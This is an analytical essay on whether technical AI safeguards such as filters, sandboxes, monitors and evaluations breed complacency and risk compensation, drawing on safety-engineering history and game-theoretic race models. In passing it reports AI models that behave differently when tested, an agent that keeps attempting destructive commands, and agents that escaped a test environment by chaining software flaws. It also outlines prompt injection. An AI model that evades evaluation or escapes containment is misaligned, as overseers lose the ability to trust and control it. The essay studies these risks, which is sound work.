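# Technical fixes, complacency and hidden vulnerabilities in AI systems and the institutions that deploy them

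## The argument and its terms

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) protect their systems mostly by technical means. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, run risky tests in sealed computing environments, and monitor the systems in use. Critics argue that relying on these protections makes organisations careless, hides real weaknesses and delays lessons they need to learn.

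The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, gives a simple example in *The AI Safety Paradox*, an essay by its founding engineer. An AI company demonstrates a chatbot that refuses to write malicious code. Software developers who build on the chatbot take the refusal as a sign that it is safe and skip security controls they would otherwise have added. Their system is then less secure, even though the chatbot itself is no worse than before. The essay names no company where this happened, so the example shows how the mechanism could work but is not evidence that it does.

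### Weinberg's technological fix

The dispute is older than modern AI. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) credits Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with coining the term "technological fix" in 1965. Weinberg meant the term as praise, and he argued for such fixes in a lecture, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), and then in a widely reprinted article, *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966).

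Weinberg argued that social problems arise because many people, each deciding separately, behave in ways that harm others. Solving such a problem by persuasion means changing all those minds and keeping them changed. A technological project needs far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, organising the Manhattan Project was simple by comparison. Weinberg therefore thought it made sense to look for devices that solve or ease social problems without requiring people to change their behaviour. His best example was contraception. An intrauterine device depends on a woman's motivation only once, whereas the pill depends on it every day. Following the campaigner Ralph Nader, he also argued that safer cars cut deaths sooner, and probably more surely, than campaigns for careful driving.

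Some of his other examples are harder to defend today. After the Watts riots in Los Angeles in 1965, Weinberg wrote to officials to propose air conditioners for poor households, on the theory that riots come with hot weather. In Weinberg's letters, Johnston found an estimate of $40 million for some 150,000 dwellings and an admission that the approach was "superficial and possibly heartless".

Weinberg did not think that technology could replace social reform. He conceded that technical fixes tend to be incomplete and unstable, and that they often swap one social problem for another. They do, however, buy time for slower remedies. His case therefore depends on two assumptions that the critics of AI safety practice doubt: that people will behave roughly as before once a fix is in place, and that someone will use the time it buys.

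A technical fix is a device, program or design change meant to reduce a danger without changing how people or organisations behave. A safeguard is any technical fix meant to prevent, detect or limit harm.

### The safeguards on AI systems

Developers carry out safety training after a language model has learned to produce text. They show the model examples of good and bad answers, or score the answers it gives, and adjust its internal numbers so that refusals and other wanted behaviour become more likely. The training makes bad answers less likely but does not rule them out.

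Filters are separate programs that inspect a user's request before the model receives it, or the model's answer before the user sees it. Developers can also filter the data a model trains on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes data filtering as the hardest safeguard to remove from a model once anyone can download it.

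A sandbox is a computing environment, meant to be sealed off from other systems, in which developers train or test a model. Sandboxes matter most for AI agents, which run commands and use other software as well as answer questions. A monitor watches a system as it runs and can raise an alarm or stop the system. It may be a person, a simple program or, increasingly, another AI model. Casper and colleagues warn that when developers hand oversight to AI, the people in charge may struggle to verify the overseer.

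An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and others are red-teaming exercises, in which people or programs act as attackers. Evaluations inform decisions about release but do not themselves block anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists reasons why they may inform those decisions badly. A benchmark stops distinguishing between models once many of them score near the top. Models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. A red team's failure to find risks does not show that the risks are low, because testers often miss bugs, especially when they have little time or access.

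Developers know that each of these safeguards can fail, so they usually rely on defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one can fail without causing harm. This works to the extent that the layers fail independently. A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that disables several layers at once. For instance, if an agent and its monitor run on the same model, an attack that works on one may well work on the other.

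### Four links and a net effect

The critics' claim has four causal links, and any of them could be true even if the others are false. A company might, for example, have an AI agent that writes and runs software, and a monitor that blocks destructive commands.

1. People watch less. The engineers stop reading the agent's commands because the monitor is there. If they now check less often than the system's real failure rate warrants, this is operator complacency.
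2. People take more risk. The team gives the agent access to the live customer database, which it would not have dared to do before. Taking more risk because one feels, or is, better protected is called risk compensation.
3. Weaknesses stay hidden. The agent tries to delete files every week, the monitor stops it every week, and nobody asks why it keeps trying.
4. The organisation learns later. With no damage there is no review, so the lesson waits for a command that the monitor does not recognise.

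Several of these may stem from organisational complacency, an institution's habit of treating the presence of a safeguard, or the absence of accidents, as proof of safety.

Whether the monitor was a bad idea depends on its net effect, which is the change in total harm once all responses to the safeguard are counted. Suppose the agent issues 100 destructive commands a year and engineers reading its work catch 60, so that 40 do damage. The company adds a monitor that catches 90, and the engineers stop reading altogether. Damage falls from 40 cases to 10, so the monitor was well worth having even though the engineers became complacent. Now suppose the team, feeling safe, also gives the agent five times as much work. At the same error rate, 50 commands get through, which is more than the original 40. The company also gets five times as much work done, and may consider that worth the added harm.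 Evidence for a link is therefore not enough to establish the net effect, though people arguing about AI safeguards often treat it as if it were.

### When reliance becomes overreliance

Critics often state their claim in terms of overreliance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published on the blog Embrace The Red in December 2025, describes a gradual and systemic over-reliance on the output of language models. If overreliance is defined as enough reliance to cause harm, the claim that it causes harm is true by definition, and no evidence could count against it. Critics could take any disaster as proof that people had relied too much and attribute any year without one to luck.

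A test for excessive reliance on a safeguard has to be usable before the outcome is known. One candidate compares the cost of a check with the expected loss it would prevent. Let *p* be the probability that the safeguard fails on a given task, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the cost of a check that would catch the failure. Checking is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *c*. If an agent issues a destructive command once in 500 tasks and the damage comes to $10,000, the expected loss is $20 a task. An engineer who could check each task for $5 but doesn't is relying too much on the safeguard, even in a month when nothing goes wrong. If the rate is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 a task and skipping the check is sensible, even if the agent issues a destructive command the next day.

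For AI safeguards, *p* is often unknown and nobody has agreed on *L*. Older fields of engineering have standard ways of determining such numbers. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reproduce a common scale on which a protective function at the lowest level may fail on 1 to 10% of the occasions that call for it, and one at the highest level on 0.001 to 0.01%. They also note that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. They argue that governments have not agreed on comparable limits for AI and that developers have filled the gap with their own standards. Without an agreed limit, no measurement can settle a disagreement between a critic and a developer about whether the company relies too heavily on a filter.

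*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) suggests a test for whole organisations that needs no failure rate, which is to read the successive versions of a company's published safety policy. The revisions should follow new information about safety if the company is learning, but follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if it is drifting. The claim needs this kind of test, and anybody could run it today on public documents, but the paper leaves it to future work.

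### How the critics argue

One strand of the criticism concerns what organisations infer from success. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, coined the term normalisation of deviance for the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because no disaster has yet followed them. Barkett and colleagues apply the idea to AI companies through four mechanisms. Production pressure shifts the burden of proof onto whoever argues for caution. False assurance from prior success leads companies to treat each uneventful release as a reason for the next. Structural secrecy keeps safety findings from decision-makers, without any conspiracy, because large organisations divide up their work. The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight, which hardly existed in AI to begin with because companies write, apply and enforce the policies that constrain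 them. On this account, a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards failure, because the drift happens through the procedures themselves.

Rehberger describes something similar in the daily work of software teams. AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them. Most days nobody attacks, so a team lets the agent's output trigger consequential actions, drops human review because last time went well, and forgets that the shortcut was temporary. The programmer Simon Willison, discussing the essay in a blog post of the same title, asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused real economic damage that made headlines. The worry is that people will learn only after the damage is done, although researchers had already demonstrated many such attacks. People can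 learn much the same lesson from a demonstration as from a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

Barkett and colleagues base their argument on the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which they chose because investigators had documented them so thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases show how the mechanisms operate but not how often they end in failure. They also acknowledge that the signs they see in AI companies, such as departing safety researchers and rewritten policies, fit equally well with organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. AI companies also know far more about this sort of danger than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, though whether that knowledge helps is an open question.

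Another strand of the argument is that safe components do not guarantee a safe system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters: organisations perceive risk poorly, reward the wrong things, are always in a rush, punish bad news, assume that safe components make safe systems, and push responsibility down to operators and users. AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases, and the title means that a component's high score is little evidence about the system around it. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty update to a popular security-scanning program, itself a safeguard, crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and finance. CIP imagines an AI version in which one agent properly declines to fetch sensitive data, a second innocently supplies a workaround, and together they commit a breach that neither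 would have committed alone.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. Kroll and colleagues also argue that people who are not in active control grow complacent and lose track of the situation, so a person who serves only as a backup to automation is generally a poor one. This is the link in which people watch less, but here the organisation also keeps the supervisor partly to have somebody to blame.

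Another of the critics' cases fits their argument less well. The risk department at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test that revealed how badly rising interest rates would hurt the bank. The department responded by changing assumptions in its risk model, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed. The test exposed the vulnerability, but the bank explained the result away. A better test would not have helped, which supports the critics' view of organisations, but the case hardly shows that testing makes things worse.

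Language can hide weaknesses too. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that the AI field has borrowed terms from safety engineering and changed their meaning. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting. They say Google DeepMind's safety framework treats safety cases as a way of setting targets, which confuses the standard a system must meet with the assessment of whether it meets it. Red-teaming in computer security means staging an attack on an organisation to see whether it notices and responds, but in AI the term has come to mean probing a model for harmful output. An official who knows the older meanings may approve a system that has only a "veneer of safety". Comparing definitions can establish that the meanings have changed, but not that any official has misread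 the terms.

### The case for technical controls

The defence of technical fixes can start with the critics' own recommendations, which are largely technical. CIP wants strict limits on data access, separate agents for separate jobs, and isolation from the wider network. Rehberger wants access checks and data cleaning applied after the model has produced its output, so that a manipulated model can do little damage. Khlaaf and Myers West want verification against set risk thresholds. These critics object to trusting the model to behave well, and they propose better engineering around it.

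There is good reason for that preference, because an access limit works regardless of mood, while an appeal to be careful has to work on every person, every day, including tired engineers. Kroll and colleagues, who are critical of quick fixes, quote with approval a principle from 1915 that a machine's guard should be designed so that the operator cannot proceed without first performing the safe act.

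Technical fixes do not all deserve the same confidence. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules for judging which are likely to succeed, as ASU News reported in *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* (2008). A fix tends to succeed when the technology itself embodies most of the cause and effect between problem and solution, when people can judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria, and when research improves a standard technical core that already exists. Vaccines meet these rules and work even in the "notoriously dysfunctional" American health system. Methods of teaching children to read fall short of them, and a century of effort has produced no clear winner. By the same rules, cutting off an agent's network access somewhat resembles a vaccine, because the harm has to travel through the connection and an engineer can test whether anything gets through.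 Safety training is closer to the teaching of reading. Even isolation needs honest testing. Barkett and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment by chaining software flaws together.

The defence's second argument, which is harder for the critics to answer, is that organisational remedies also breed complacency. Kroll and colleagues, themselves critics, supply most of the evidence. Audits and documentation can turn into "expensive but meaningless rituals", a phrase they take from the accounting scholar Michael Power. Large amounts of irrelevant paperwork can be worse than none. In experiments, official devil's advocates appointed by managers have limited effect if colleagues regard the dissent as a formality. Even a safety culture becomes a hazard when people think that installing one has solved the problem. If a certificate can make an organisation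 complacent just as a filter can, complacency is not an objection specific to technical fixes. A fair comparison between technical and organisational remedies would include the complacency each causes, and none of the critics here makes that comparison.

Site reliability engineering, a practice at large internet companies, combines technical measurement with an agreement among managers. Software measures how often a service fails, and managers agree in advance on an error budget, the amount of failure they will tolerate. Once a team has used up the budget, new launches wait. Managers can overrule this, but the process is deliberately difficult. The measurement would have no effect without the agreement, and the agreement would be hard to enforce without the measurement. Casper and colleagues reach a compatible view of AI. In their view, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents,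 which supports the defenders of safeguards, but better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them, which supports the critics.

Both camps draw on Ralph Nader. Weinberg sent him an admiring letter about car safety as a technological fix, and Nader wrote back with older examples such as stair railings and machine guards. Kroll and colleagues took their title from his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which they read as an attack on narrow explanations of accidents. Both readings are fair. Safer cars made it unnecessary to reform every driver, but it took a public campaign to get manufacturers to build them.

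### What each kind of evidence can test

The four links and the net effect need different kinds of evidence. An experiment can show that people check less without showing that anyone is harmed. Death rates can show that a safeguard saves lives overall, even if its users grow careless. Accident reports are biased because investigators start from a failure and rarely study organisations that took the same shortcuts without having an accident.

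| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and models | Whether a link, or a harmful net effect, follows from stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold in practice |
| Studies of people supervising automation | Whether people watch less | What a whole organisation does over several years |
| Outcome statistics | The net effect | Which link produced it, and what else changed in the same period |
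| Accident investigations | How the links joined up in one case | How often the same conditions end safely |
| Tests of AI safeguards | Whether weaknesses stay hidden behind training, filters or monitors | How the people who rely on the safeguard respond to it |
| The AI incidents of 2026 | Whether a safeguard failed, was missing or was off | How common such failures are, given so few cases |
| Research on organisational learning | Whether organisations learn from small failures or wait for large ones | Whether a safeguard caused the delay |

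## Theory and models: when a safeguard can raise total risk

A simple model shows how much people would have to change their behaviour before a safeguard did no good:

*expected harm = exposure × hazard × (1 − effectiveness)*

Exposure is how much of a dangerous activity people carry out. Hazard is the harm each unit of that activity would cause without the safeguard, and effectiveness is the share of that harm the safeguard prevents. Suppose a company gives an AI agent 1,000 tasks a year and, without protection, one in ten would do damage, making 100 harmful cases. A filter that prevents 60% of them leaves 40. The total would return to 100 if the company gave the agent 2.5 times as many tasks, or twice as many tasks that were each 25% more hazardous.

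In general, exposure has to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − effectiveness) to cancel a safeguard. The factor is 1.25 for a safeguard that prevents 20% of harm and 10 for one that prevents 90%, so behaviour has to change far more to cancel a strong safeguard than a weak one. Anyone who claims that a strong safeguard increased total harm therefore has to explain where the extra exposure came from.

### Why people might take more risk

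The economist Sam Peltzman gave the classic explanation in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Drivers accept some chance of injury in order to arrive quickly. Seat belts make crashes less harmful, so driving faster adds less to a driver's expected injury. People usually do more of something when its drawbacks shrink, and Peltzman expected drivers to speed up. His road-death statistics are more disputed than this reasoning, which doesn't require anybody to be careless or confused. Drivers who speed up are better off by their own standards, but pedestrians are worse off because they face faster cars and get no protection from the seat belts.

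This reasoning doesn't determine how much faster people will drive. The size of the offset depends on how strongly exposure responds to risk. Let *f* be the safeguard's effectiveness, and let η be the percentage by which exposure rises when the risk per task falls by 1%. If η is constant, exposure grows by a factor of (1 − *f*)^(−η), and total harm becomes (1 − *f*)^(1 − η) times its old level. The offset is therefore partial when η is below 1, full when it equals 1, and more than full when it is above 1. In the example of the agent, the 60% filter would cut damage from 100 cases to 40 if exposure stayed the same. With an η of 0.5, there would be about 63 cases; with an η of 1, there would be 100; and with an η of 1.2, there would be about 120.

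Those figures assume that people know how well the safeguard works. Suppose the company believes the filter prevents 90% of damage when it really prevents 60%. With η at only 0.5, the company gives the agent about 3.2 times as many tasks, and damage rises to 126 cases. This version of the argument seems to me the most useful for critics of AI safeguards, because it only requires people to overrate the filter, not to be especially reckless.

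### How a rational developer can cancel the gain

Even a developer who judges the risk correctly may respond to a safeguard by adding more risk than the safeguard removed. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, models a single AI lab that chooses the capability *C* of the system it deploys, given the amount *S* of safety work that other people have done. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−*C*/*S*), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The lab gets a benefit of *C* + *k* if there is no catastrophe and zero if there is one, where *k* is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe.

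The lab picks *C* to maximise exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*). Setting the derivative to zero gives *C* = *S* − *k*, as long as *S* is greater than *k*. The chance of survival is then exp(−(1 − *k*/*S*)).

If *k* is zero, the chance of survival is about 37% however much safety work anyone does, which is a full offset. If *k* is positive, as it presumably is for most people, safety work makes survival less likely. For example, when *k* is 1 and *S* is 1, the lab deploys nothing and survival is certain. If *S* rises to 2, the lab deploys a capability of 1 and the chance of survival falls to 61%. If *S* rises to 4, it deploys 3 and the chance falls to 47%.

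The essay illustrates this with aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

The result depends on the assumption that more capability is always worth having. If capability above 3 is of no use to the lab, safety work first lowers the chance of survival and then raises it. Raising *S* from 4 to 8 lifts that chance from 47% to 69%, and an *S* of 30 lifts it to 90%. Aviation fits this pattern too. Airlines have little to gain from flying recklessly, so once flying was established they kept most of each safety improvement. Racing drivers, by contrast, can win by going slightly faster, and the essay reports especially strong evidence of risk compensation among them.

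The author expects the offset to be partial in most fields, partly because people take time to respond and are safer in the meantime. For AI, the offset depends largely on whether developers are holding back out of fear of accidents. A commenter on the essay argued that they were not, in which case a new safeguard would give them no reason to speed up. The author mostly agreed, but thought developers could start holding back as systems became more dangerous. This implies that safeguards are most likely to backfire with cautious developers, since reckless ones are already going as fast as they can.

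### What several layers can hide

Defence in depth is much weaker when a single failure can disable every layer. If three independent layers each miss 10% of dangerous events, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, get past all of them. If a common-cause failure also disables all three layers on 2% of occasions, the share that gets through rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times as much. Adding a fourth such layer, disabled by the same failure, would only reduce this to about 2.0%. Halving the chance of the common-cause failure would reduce it to about 1.1%.

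Three layers with a shared flaw are still much better than one layer that misses 10%, but failures can rise if a company plans around the wrong number. Say it faces 1,000 dangerous events a year and one layer lets 100 through. Adding two more layers cuts that to 21, but the company assumes the layers fail independently and calculates 1. Feeling very safe, it expands the work tenfold. It expects 10 failures a year and gets 210, more than twice as many as it had with a single layer.

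Layers can also hide each other's failures. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described this as a "fallacy" of defence in depth. When one layer breaks, the others still prevent the accident, so nobody gets a signal that anything is wrong. The psychologist James Reason developed the point in *Human Error* (1990), arguing that faults in design, maintenance and management can lie dormant for years until they combine with an operator's mistake. Rasmussen later added that people under pressure to save money will take shortcuts on their own layer, because they see the savings and no harm follows. Whether the shortcut is safe depends on the state of the other layers, which other people are also weakening.

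Suppose a system faces 100 dangerous events a year and has three independent layers of protection that each miss 10%. An accident then happens about once a decade. If the second layer silently stops working, the rate rises to about one a year, and the organisation may go many months without noticing. The third layer's records would change much sooner, because about ten events a year would reach it instead of one. Reason and Rasmussen therefore give a good account of how weaknesses could stay hidden, but whether they do depends on whether people check what each layer catches or only count accidents.

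### Normal accidents and the trouble with redundancy

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had studied the Three Mile Island accident, was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he sorted technologies by two properties. In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, leaving little time to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, whereas a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that in such systems, small failures will eventually combine into an accident nobody foresaw. He called these accidents normal, though they may be rare, because they follow from the structure of the system.

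On this theory, a safeguard is one more part that can interact with the rest of the system. The designers of the Fermi reactor near Detroit added zirconium as a safety measure. In 1966 a piece of it came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he set out three ways backups can backfire. They can add common-cause failures, encourage shirking because each person assumes somebody else will catch the problem, and lead an organisation to take more risk than the backups justify. Shirking and extra risk-taking are the first two links in the critics' claim, that people watch less and take more risk.

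Shirking has to be severe before it cancels the benefit of a backup. An inspector who catches 90% of faults misses 10%, and two such inspectors working independently miss 1%. If each relaxes and catches only 70%, together they miss 9%, which is barely better than one careful inspector. The pair does worse than one careful inspector only when each catches less than about 68%.

Guards are the clearest example of Sagan's common-cause argument. Suppose one guard in 1,000 would help thieves steal nuclear material. A site with 10 guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one such guard, and a site with 50 has about a 5% chance. More guards make an attack from outside harder, but past some point they may add more risk from insiders than they remove from outsiders.

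### High-reliability organisations

Other researchers thought Perrow had underestimated what organisations can do. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity supply, where organisations ran dangerous and complicated technology with very few serious accidents. The researchers attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks by people who took them seriously, and unusual attention to small mistakes. In one much-repeated story, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the flight deck. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony.

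Perrow had argued that no organisation could manage both complexity and tight coupling, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control. The Berkeley group replied that aircraft carriers combine the two. They run on strict hierarchy most of the time, but even a junior sailor who sees danger can halt flight operations.

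Neither a long record without accidents nor a single accident can settle this dispute. Perrow's theory allows for rare accidents, so it is compatible with an accident-free decade, and a defender of high-reliability theory can respond to any accident by deciding that the organisation was not so reliable after all. A fair test would classify organisations before anyone knew their accident records. The results would favour Perrow if organisations with the same technology but very different habits had similar rates of serious accidents, or if new safeguards were repeatedly found among the causes. They would favour high-reliability theory if accident rates fell where organisations adopted the Berkeley group's practices and small failures reliably led to repairs.

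Sagan tried something like this with the archives of the American nuclear forces. The forces had never caused an accidental nuclear war, so high-reliability theory should have described them well. He found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, apparently a bear, climbing the base fence and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed interceptors before an officer stopped them. Sagan also found that the military often played down such events and learned little from them.

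His evidence counts against the more optimistic accounts of high reliability, but it comes from one organisation, and someone did stop the aircraft. Neither theory quantifies how often a safeguard does more harm than good.

### When rivals race

Competition can strengthen risk compensation, because a developer who uses a safety improvement to go faster may also beat a rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to use a powerful technology. Each state gains knowledge over time. In every round it can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's chances of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely, so each state has a reason to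 wait. The states also differ in enmity, which measures how much each hates to lose.

In one worked case with low enmity, the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the risk from the most powerful version is above about 20%, there is an equilibrium (neither side gains by changing course) in which both states wait at first and use only the weaker version if they draw level. If that risk is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Lowering the risk from 21% to 16% can therefore raise the total chance of disaster. Lowering the risk further, from 16% to 10%, is purely beneficial because the states are already as reckless as they can be.

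This implies that safety research is more likely to make bitter rivals safer, even though they are more dangerous overall, because they would deploy the risky version anyway. The published abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* accordingly limits its warning to cases where competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. In those cases, risk compensation weakens or reverses safety gains.

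Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a related model, by Robert Trager and others, in which companies trade safety against performance. In this model too, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. But once companies reach a level of performance that would be too costly to exceed, further safety improvements always reduce risk. A breakthrough can raise total risk only under restrictive assumptions, and the group considers this outcome "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Stafford and colleagues' results may differ partly because the states in their model choose from a few versions of the technology, so a small improvement can trigger a large jump in danger.

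The kind of safety improvement also matters. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms whose capabilities grow while safety research advances at a fixed speed. The firms face no risk as long as capabilities stay level with safety. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can either race or keep their capabilities level with safety.

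In the simplest case, the hazard is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give two hazard thresholds, 0.5 and 1. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Below 0.5, the firms race and cannot sustain pacing. Between the two, either can happen. A safeguard that cuts the hazard from 1.2 to 0.4 therefore moves the firms from pacing, which carries no risk, to racing, which makes disaster certain eventually.

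In this model, making an accident less likely encourages racing, but faster safety research discourages it. Such research raises the speed at which firms can safely advance, so they gain less by racing. If safety advances at 90% of the firms' top speed, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a hazard of 0.4 is high enough to make the firms pace themselves again.

In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms with too little confidence that their rivals are rational race until disaster in every equilibrium. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), an industry split among more firms puts more of its resources into speed and less into safety.

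Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much of a safety improvement AI labs would offset by racing faster. Three labs race through a period of rapid AI progress with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26–34% of the gain. The labs also race faster when safety research becomes less productive, because a month of delay then improves safety less.

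These percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Even in the fierce race between Gan's labs, the safeguard keeps about 70% of its benefit, which makes it well worth having. The larger reversals come from models in which developers were holding back before the improvement arrived. That condition may be becoming more realistic. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that the leaders of several rival companies voiced support. If these companies do slow down, a safeguard that makes them comfortable speeding up again could do more harm than it does today.

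### An experiment with a race

Experiments can show whether people behave like the players in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a technology company racing against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

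Only the winner risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that differed between groups. The researchers had planned to compare maximums of 60% and 90%, and later added a group with a maximum of 10%.

The planned comparison showed no effect. In the main sample, which covers play from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices either. The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. That difference was statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not in regressions that controlled for players' backgrounds. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group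 and 23% of the 60% group.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one of the main regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen it. The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regressions, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this result was just significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate had the opposite sign. The researchers planned neither analysis in advance and caution that the associations may not be causal.

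So the players responded weakly to risk, perhaps slightly to falling behind, and most clearly to what their rival had just done. Cutting the maximum risk from 60% to 10% is roughly like adding a safeguard that is 83% effective. By the formula at the start of this section, exposure would have to rise sixfold to cancel it, but unsafe choices rose by only about 15%. A typical player's risk of a setback after winning fell from about 33% to about 6%.

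However, the design made a full offset impossible. Players in the 60% group already chose Unsafe more than half the time, so even choosing it in every round would not have doubled their exposure. A real company can increase its exposure much more, for example by giving an AI agent ten times as much work.

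## Studies of people supervising automation

The critics' claim that people watch less when a safeguard is present is the easiest part of their argument to test in a laboratory. Psychologists were already worried about this lapse in attention in the early 1980s, when computers were taking over routine control in factories and aircraft cockpits.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can increase the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but they leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

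Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge called supervising an automated system an impossible task. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the person supervising it can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

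Taking over is no easier, partly because skills fade without use. The same concern has since been raised about doctors who use AI in endoscopy and about the crew of Air France 447. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly cannot prepare this way. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

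The paper is an argument with examples, and some of the examples show people trusting a machine too little. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching the process to manual. In another researcher's study, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Experiments are needed to determine whether people usually trust machines too much.

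### The flight-simulator experiments

*The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002), a NASA report, describes an early experiment by Thackray and Touchstone in 1989 that found little sign of complacency. Participants monitored simulated air traffic with an aid that helped them resolve possible collisions. The aid failed twice in a two-hour session, and participants reacted slowly to the first failure but faster to the second.

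Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at the Catholic University of America, and two colleagues suspected that this experiment had been too short and too easy. Its participants had only one job, whereas pilots have several. They therefore ran two experiments in which 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions, and reported the results in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a 24-person experiment with the same design in more detail.

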